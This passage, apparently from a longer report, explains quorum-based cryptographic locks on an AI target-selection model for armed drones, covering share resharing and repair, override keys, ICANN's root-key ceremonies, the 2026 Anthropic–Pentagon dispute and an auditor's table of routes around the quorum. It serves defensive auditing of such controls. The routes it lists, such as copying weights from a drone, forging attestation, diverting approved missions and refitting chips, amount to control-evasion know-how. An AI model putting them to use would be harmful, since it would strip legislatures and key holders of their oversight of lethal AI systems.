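The force can reduce this risk by keeping shares in tamper-resistant devices that can't export them, and destroying each device when its holder leaves. It should also replace the key itself every few years. Old shares would still open copies of old models, but not new models.

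### Passing the key to a new group

The old group can change the holders without assembling the key by splitting its own shares into shares for the new group. In the small example, suppose holders 1, 2 and 3 want to pass the key to successors A, B and C, any two of whom will be able to act. Each old holder multiplies their new share by the usual 3, −3 or 1, which gives 6, 29 and 7 modulo 31. These add up to 42, which is 11 modulo 31. Each old holder then treats their result as a secret and splits it into shares for the successors, using a straight line because the new quorum is two.

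| Old holder | Line | Share for A (x = 1) | Share for B (x = 2) | Share for C (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + 4x | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| 2 | 29 + 10x | 8 | 18 | 28 |
| 3 | 7 + 9x | 16 | 25 | 3 |
| Total, modulo 31 | | 3 | 26 | 18 |

A and B can recover the secret because 2·3 − 26 = −20, which is again 11 modulo 31. This procedure is called resharing. The public key stays the same, so nobody has to change the encrypted files on the drones.

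The example also changed the quorum from 3-of-5 to 2-of-3. Using the same method to raise a quorum can give false confidence. If the force moves from 4-of-7 to 5-of-7, any four holders who kept their old shares can still rebuild the key. To be sure of the higher quorum, the force has to create a new key.

Any five of the seven holders can also reshare the key to anyone, including the commander alone. The force's charter might require six holders to approve a change of holders, but cryptography can't enforce that while five shares are enough to rebuild the key.

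### When shares are lost

The other holders can replace one lost share. If holder 4 loses the share 21, holders 1, 2 and 3 can calculate it, because 1·2 − 3·11 + 3·7 = −10, which is 21 modulo 31. Before sending their own shares to holder 4, they must add the values of a random polynomial that equals zero at x = 4. This disguises their shares and cancels out of the result. Without it, holder 4 could work out the key. A holder who missed a refresh needs the same repair. If a thief took the lost device, the holders should also refresh all the shares.

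Holders should repair losses promptly. If each share has a 2% chance of being lost in a year and none are repaired, the chance of losing at least three of the seven within ten years is 12%. If the holders repair losses every year, the chance of losing at least three in any single year of that decade is about 0.26%.

If only four shares are left, nobody can recover the key to the model weights, and the engineers would have to train the model again. An unencrypted copy of the weights might spare them that work, but its existence would mean the encryption had already failed to protect the model. If the holders lost the firmware-signing key instead, the drones would stop working as their licences expired, unless the chips had a spare public key in their fuses.

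### Backups, recovery quorums and override keys

The simplest protection against loss is for each holder to keep a backup of their share, but an attacker could steal the backup. If each backup has a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance that an attacker can get a given share rises from 10% to 14.5%. The risk of a wrongful release rises from 0.018% to 0.10%, almost six times as high. Keeping all seven backups in one vault would be far worse, because the person in charge of the vault would have a quorum.

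A recovery quorum is a second group that can restore the key if the first group can't. The holders can create its shares by resharing to the second group while keeping their own. An attacker will choose whichever group is easier to corrupt. If any three of five recovery holders can act, the risk that enough of them are corrupted is 0.86%, nearly 50 times that of the main quorum. A recovery group as strong as the main one would still double the total risk, to about 0.035%. Its members should also be different people from the main holders, because bribing someone who belongs to both groups would give an attacker two shares.

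An emergency override key lets one person unlock the drones when the quorum can't meet. Officials will be tempted to ask for one after the first lockout. But a president with an override key never needs the other holders, so the force effectively has a quorum of one. The chip could wait 72 hours before accepting the override, and any three holders could cancel it during that time. That would protect against a rash president, but not against one who arrests the holders before they can cancel the override.

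An override key that can only lock the drones is safer. Stealing it wouldn't help someone planning a coup, although a foreign enemy could use it to ground the force. The force could limit the damage by letting five holders reverse the lock.

### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS), which translates internet names into numeric addresses, has used a quorum of key holders in public since 2010. Computers detect forged DNS answers by checking digital signatures that depend on a single top-level key, the root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps this key in tamper-resistant boxes at two sites in the United States. Each site has seven outside volunteers, called crypto officers, and at least three must take part to activate a box. Seven other volunteers hold recovery cards, and five of these volunteers can help restore the key from an encrypted backup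 if the boxes fail.

Each box contains the whole root key, and the volunteers only help to switch it on, so it is not a threshold key. The volunteers also have an easier job than the drone force's key holders. About four times a year, on camera, they check that the staff are following a published script, and they don't have to judge whether a mission is lawful.

Even so, ICANN had to postpone a ceremony in February 2020 because staff couldn't open one of the safes, and a locksmith had to drill it. The delay did no harm because each ceremony prepares signatures months ahead. The drone force might not have that much time to fix a similar problem.

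The pandemic then made travel impossible. Some officers sent ICANN's staff the keys to the deposit boxes that held their cards, so that a ceremony could go ahead without them. This was sensible for the internet, but it gave the means of approval to the people the officers were supposed to watch. In the drone force, a commander could use a real or invented epidemic to ask for the same thing.

Replacing the root key has also been slow. The original plan was to change it every three years, but the current change is only the second, after one in 2018. ICANN blames the pandemic and a later switch to new hardware, which required generating another key. The new key first appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025 and is due to start signing on 11 October 2026, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. DNS-OARC lists 11 January 2027 as the date for revoking the old key.

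The overlap is long because computers that update automatically have to see the new key for 30 days before they trust it, and others get it through software updates. By late July 2026, more than 95% of the systems that report their status had adopted the new key. The same rate in the drone force would leave up to 50 drones on the old key. The force could move faster because it owns all its drones, but it should keep a list of those still using the old key and set a date after which the old holders won't approve them.

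### Who can dismiss a key holder

A ruler who can dismiss key holders and choose their successors can lawfully fill the quorum with loyalists, at least on paper. The law used to remove key holders may not need to mention them. In 2012 Hungary lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200 of them. The EU's highest court ruled against the change that November, after many had left.

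Resharing offers some protection because a ruler who dismisses a judge by decree still needs five existing holders to create a share for the successor. This protection disappears if the share belongs to an institution. If the high court keeps its device in a safe, a ruler who controls the court can take the share without any resharing. Tying each share to a named person, with a PIN that only that person knows, makes this harder, but every death or resignation then requires resharing or a repair.

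The force's charter can also restrict replacements:

| Rule | What it prevents | How a ruler might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Five existing holders must consent | Appointment by decree | Let seats fall vacant, then demand emergency powers to fill them |
| A 60-day delay | An overnight takeover | Declare an emergency and waive the delay |
| Staggered terms | Replacing everyone at once | Stay in office, or change the law on terms |
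| Public notice | Secret replacement | Act openly, with a loyal parliament |

Consent is the strongest of these rules, because resharing needs five holders anyway. But it can cause deadlock. If the holders can't agree on successors and three seats fall vacant, the remaining four can't approve a mission or appoint anyone. The quorum should therefore approve a successor for each holder while all seven seats are full.

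Staggered terms only delay a ruler who wants to control the keys. If each holder serves seven years and one term ends each year, a ruler who fills every vacancy can block missions after three years and approve them after five. If four holders already obey the ruler, filling one vacancy is enough to approve missions. Limiting each branch of government to two seats, as suggested earlier, works better.

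A delay is useful only if the old holders keep their powers until it ends, so that they can refuse to release the key while a court considers the dismissals. Public notice gives the court and everyone else time to react, but foreign intelligence services can also use it to learn whom to approach. The notice could name the office each new holder comes from and omit the location of the device.

### When Anthropic refused the Pentagon

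The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how a government may respond to a refusal. The comparison is limited because the dispute concerned contract terms, not a cryptographic lock.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days from 24 February to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and accept "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March he formally declared its products a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts.

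The Pentagon argued that the restrictions gave Anthropic an "operational veto" over military operations. Anthropic replied in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it had no way to see, change or switch off a model that the Pentagon had deployed in its classified systems, and no "back door or remote kill switch". Anthropic accepted that it could influence a model before deployment. The Pentagon had submitted a declaration that Anthropic could also do so afterwards.

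*Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that US officials acknowledged during the case that Anthropic had no such access, as the company had said. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco wrote in August that it "undisputedly lacks any such access". The Pentagon could therefore have broken the contract terms and the model would have kept running, unless its training made it refuse.

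Lin struck down one of two risk designations, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which rested on a different law. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Key holders are likely to face the same objection, since a quorum gate is meant to make a model unavailable.

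The appeals court's decision is the latest ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has overturned several similar rulings in the government's favor since 2018.

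Meanwhile the Pentagon found other suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes a senior official, Emil Michael, as saying in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved. Michael also called relying on a single model a mistake. A Taiwanese news report, 吳 (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, relays the BBC's account that the Pentagon had confirmed it no longer used Anthropic's products, though several sources said Claude had remained in use until early October. The switch thus took about seven months for a product deeply built into military systems. A commander whose key holders refuse could also try switching models, and if the drones' chips accept any model, a replacement might take days.

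The dispute also shows how easily an official can set aside a waiting period. The law the appeals court considered normally gives a company notice and 30 days to respond before a designation. Hegseth skipped this step by invoking an exception for urgent national security needs. Anthropic objected that he had justified the urgency in a single sentence while letting the military use Claude for up to six more months. The court upheld the designation anyway. If the drone force's charter has an emergency exception to its 60-day delay, only the existing quorum should be able to invoke it, not the ruler who wants new key holders.

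## Checking that the quorum cannot be avoided

An auditor of the drone force has to find the easiest way to fly an armed mission without five genuine approvals, because a commander could use that way however hard the others are.

### Listing the ways around

The auditor can work backwards from an armed drone in flight. The drone needs a working chip, firmware that the chip accepts, and readable weights. The auditor asks where the commander could get each of these without the quorum. Some routes take several steps, so the auditor also has to try combinations of steps.

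The table covers the version of the force in which every drone carries the model, with encrypted weights and signed firmware. The times are rough guesses that a real auditor would replace with measurements.

| Route | Who could do it alone | What they would need | Time | Would anyone notice? | Could the force undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the approval step | Nobody | Five signatures on the altered firmware | – | – | – |
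| Use shares kept in one place | Whoever runs the safe | Five shares or backups | Minutes | Probably not | Only for future models, with a new key |
| Take a copy during training | One engineer | A memory card | Minutes | Perhaps not | No |
| Copy the weights from a running drone | The commander's workshop | One approved mission and laboratory equipment | Months | Probably not | No |
| Forge a drone's attestation | The commander's workshop | The signing key from one chip, and one approved order | Months | Probably not | No |
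| Mislead the holders | One staff officer | A false but believable order | A day | Only if a holder checks | Not if someone copies the model |
| Divert an approved mission | The commander | A false position signal | Minutes | Yes, if someone is watching the flight | It ends when the permission expires |
| Fit new chips and load another model | The commander's workshop | Replacement chips and a usable model | Months to prepare, hours to fit | Yes, during fitting | Yes, by removing the chips |
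| Replace the holders | The ruler | A loyal parliament | Days to years | Yes | Only until the new holders act |

The auditor can stop after finding five key shares in one safe, or an engineer who can carry a copy of the model out of the data centre, because the gate would then delay a commander by only a few minutes.

If the force has fixed both problems, the easiest way to avoid the quorum depends on what the commander wants. For a single attack, the easiest way is to divert an approved mission, which gives the commander 40 drones for up to six hours. To take over the whole force permanently, the commander needs new chips and the model weights, which can be copied from one drone. Ten technicians who each take half an hour to change a chip could convert 40 drones in two hours and all 1,000 in 50 hours.

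The auditor might therefore conclude that the commander could bypass the gate with some months of secret workshop time and about two days of visible work. If a freely downloadable model flies the drones well enough, the commander doesn't have to copy anything. Raising the quorum from five to six would not make this route take any longer.

Delay is also one purpose of nuclear locks. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) defines use control as measures that allow authorised use and "prevent or delay" unauthorised use.

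### The same list for a data centre

In the other version of the force, the drones carry only an autopilot, and the model that selects targets stays on the holders' servers. The commander's workshop has no target-selection weights to extract, so the weakest point is now the people inside the building that houses the servers.

Suppose the holders approve a mission for 40 drones and the servers load the model. An administrator could then connect another 400 drones to the model within minutes. The data key is already in the servers' memory, so this requires no further approval unless the servers' program also checks each drone against the order.

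| | Model on every drone | Model in one data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest point | Any one drone in the commander's workshop | Any administrator who can connect drones to a running model |
| Time needed | Months, then about two days | Minutes |
| Warning signs | Few until the chips are changed | Extra connections |
| After discovery | The copy works indefinitely | The holders can switch off the servers |
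| Most useful repair | Inspectors in the hangars | Automatic checks, and an off-switch for the holders |

The data centre is quicker to misuse, but the misuse is easier to stop. How well this safeguard works depends on how soon the holders notice the extra drones and cut the power. If nobody reads the connection records over a weekend, the commander could keep using the extra drones until Monday. The commander could still fit new chips to the drones, but would have to find a target-selection model elsewhere.

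### Drills that produce evidence

The entries on the list are only opinions and need to be tested. Most drills should use a training model that flies a fixed circuit and can't select targets. It should have its own data key, encrypted to the quorum's real public key, so that the holders use their real shares without unlocking the combat model. Permissive action links have training codes for the same reason.

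However, a fake drill would be a good way to trick five holders. Each holder's device should therefore identify the training model by the model's encrypted data key, not by the label the commander's staff put on the request.

To test a refusal, ground crews first remove the drones' weapons. The key holders then turn down an order for the combat model, and a team with the commander's full access tries to use the drones anyway. The team should include drones that have just finished an approved mission in the test, because a faulty one may still have the data key in memory. Aarne and Petrie suggest rewarding teams that break into chip production during authorised tests, and the force could likewise reward teams that get around the quorum. If any drone runs the model, the gate has failed. A test in which no drone runs it is weaker evidence that the gate works, because an attack that works 14%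 of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row.

**Missing holders.** The auditor picks two holders by lot and tells them not to answer. The other five should be able to unlock the training model. With three missing, the drones must stay locked. Two drills, one with holders 1 to 5 and one with holders 3 to 7, are enough to test every share and would expose a bad one. The calls should come without warning, some at night. If each holder answers only 18 calls out of 20, the auditor should estimate the risk of a lockout using an availability closer to 90% than the assumed 95%.

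**False displays.** The auditor sends a training request in which the readable text names the border district but the coordinates point to the capital. If each holder independently has a 50% chance of missing the discrepancy, at least five of the seven will approve 23% of the time. If better displays and practice reduce each holder's chance to 20%, that falls to 0.47%. The results will be much worse if all the holders rely on the same faulty display.

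### Checking copies and firmware

The force should keep an inventory of every readable copy of the weights, with its location, purpose, erasure date and the person responsible. Inspectors can search disks and backup tapes for a few distinctive strings of numbers from the weights. This search will miss a copy that a thief has encrypted under another key, so inspectors should also ask about any large file that looks like random data and has no owner.

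Aarne and Petrie propose that chips record when they are switched on and off, and that owners explain any gaps. For drones, it is more useful to check whether the model ever ran outside an approved mission. The record must be kept in protected memory, or the commander's staff could edit it.

Two independent teams can check the firmware by each building it from the published source code with the same tools and settings. If the build is fully repeatable, both results will have the same hash as the firmware the holders signed. A mismatch means somebody signed something else or the build isn't repeatable, and the holders should refuse to renew licences until they know which.

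A match doesn't show that the source code is safe, so experts still have to read it. A match also doesn't show what the chip is running. Petrie and Aarne warn that auditors may find it harder to verify firmware on a proprietary chip than on a separate processor built for the purpose.

### What nuclear inspectors missed

US nuclear surety inspections are the nearest published precedent. According to Aftergood's *USAF Upgrades Secrecy of Nuclear Weapons Inspections* (2017), they cover a unit's ability to store, move, lock, unlock and use its weapons. The Defense Science Board's *Nuclear Weapons Inspections for the Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2008) reports that a typical Air Force inspection took 65 to 80 inspectors six to eight days, and that each unit had one every 18 months.

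These large inspections still missed a serious problem. In August 2007, the Air Force moved nuclear weapons without authorisation from Minot to Barksdale, two of its bases. Bomber units had stopped formally recording each change of custody and assumed that custody hadn't changed unless a weapon was due to leave the base, so a single mistake could go uncaught. Inspectors had regularly examined weapons movements, but the Board found no mention in their reports of the failure to record custody changes.

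Over the next eight months, when inspectors should have been most alert, 20 of 21 inspections ended in a "satisfactory" rating, a result the Board called "somewhat incredible". A separate Defense Department team that took part in the inspections thought five units were unsatisfactory, but only the Air Force's rating counted.

The drone force's auditor should therefore report to the key holders, and the commander should have no power to change the result. The Board instead advised leaving inspections under the senior commander responsible for the force, which makes sense if the aim is a force that works when ordered, but not if the lock is meant to restrain that commander.

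One successful bypass should be enough to fail the drone force's entire inspection. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Wing Falls Short in Inspection* reports that the 341st Missile Wing, which had 150 of the country's 450 Minuteman missiles, failed an entire inspection because of errors in one exercise. The Air Force's surprise inspections are also worth copying, though they have been rare. The magazine's *Bomb Wing Undergoes Nuclear Inspection* describes one at Barksdale that was the wing's first in more than 15 years.

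Since 2017 the Air Force has classified even the pass or fail grades, saying that this hides vulnerabilities from adversaries. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists told Aftergood that decades of published results had caused no reported harm, and that the change "sure looks handy" for hiding embarrassing failures. The drone force could keep the details of each weakness secret until it has fixed them but still publish its grades, because without them parliament can't tell whether its veto still works.

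### How many chips to test

Some tests, such as imaging a chip's circuits in detail, are too slow or destructive to run on every chip, so they have to be run on a sample. If 1,000 chips were altered, Aarne and Petrie's random sample of one finished chip in 1,000 would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them.

For a 95% chance, the sampling rate p must satisfy (1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05, where the left side is the chance that every altered chip goes untested. This gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000), or about 0.003. On a production run of 100,000 chips, inspectors would test 300 instead of 100. These figures assume that the test always detects an altered chip. If it misses one in five, the chance of catching at least one falls from 95% to 91%.

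A commander may need far fewer than 1,000 altered chips. Inspectors who want a 95% chance of testing at least one altered chip in the finished force of 1,000 drones would have to test 71 drones if 40 are altered, 258 if ten are altered and 950 if only one is. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch a corrupt factory, but it would probably miss a workshop that has opened one drone unless inspectors tested almost the whole force. Inspectors should run quick checks, such as reading the quorum's public key from the fuses, on every drone.

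Aarne and Petrie would also give each buyer a random selection of chips, so that somebody who rigs a batch can't count on receiving it.

### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate establishes

The holders' devices will probably come with certificates under FIPS 140-3, the current US standard for cryptographic hardware and software. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) explains that accredited laboratories test each product against the standard in 11 areas and US and Canadian officials review the results. US agencies treat encryption without this validation as providing no protection.

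SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained* summarises the standard's four levels. Level 1 requires approved algorithms but no physical protection. Level 2 adds signs of tampering and access according to a user's role. Level 3 adds resistance to tampering and checks each user's identity, and level 4 is the strictest. An auditor would see from a broken seal at level 2 that somebody had opened a device, but perhaps only after a coup. Petrie and Aarne accept visible evidence of tampering for checking past use, but want a chip that has to guarantee future behaviour to disable itself if somebody tampers with it.

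A product's overall security level can mislead a buyer. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Selecting a CMVP validated product* advises looking at the ratings for the functions the buyer needs. For a key share that a thief might steal, the physical security rating is probably the most important.

The certificate also leaves out much of what the holders need to know. NIST does not assess the supplier's ownership, the supplier's reputation or the supply chain, and it doesn't test algorithms outside its approved list. A device could therefore have a valid certificate even though nobody has tested the part that computes partial results for the quorum. NIST (2025) adds that the certificate involves no reliability test or warranty and covers only the validated version of the product. A software update can end the validation even if it makes the device safer.

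Buyers may also have few devices to choose from. NIST planned to move certificates issued under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to a historical list on 21 September 2026, though agencies may keep using those products in existing systems. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, counted 285 products under review for the new standard in July 2026 and another 234 in laboratory testing.

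### Proving that no copy exists

None of these tests can prove that nobody has a readable copy of the weights. Help Net Security points out that software leaves inspectors "nothing to weigh or count". Aarne and Petrie think it would be very hard to prove that a government has no secret data centre, and a memory card holding the weights is much easier to hide.

A search that finds no copy of the model should make the auditor only somewhat more confident that none exists. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a copy exists, and a search would find an existing copy half the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90), or 5.3%. Searching the same buildings again hardly helps if the copy is somewhere else. The force could pass every drill while an engineer who left two years ago still has a copy at home.
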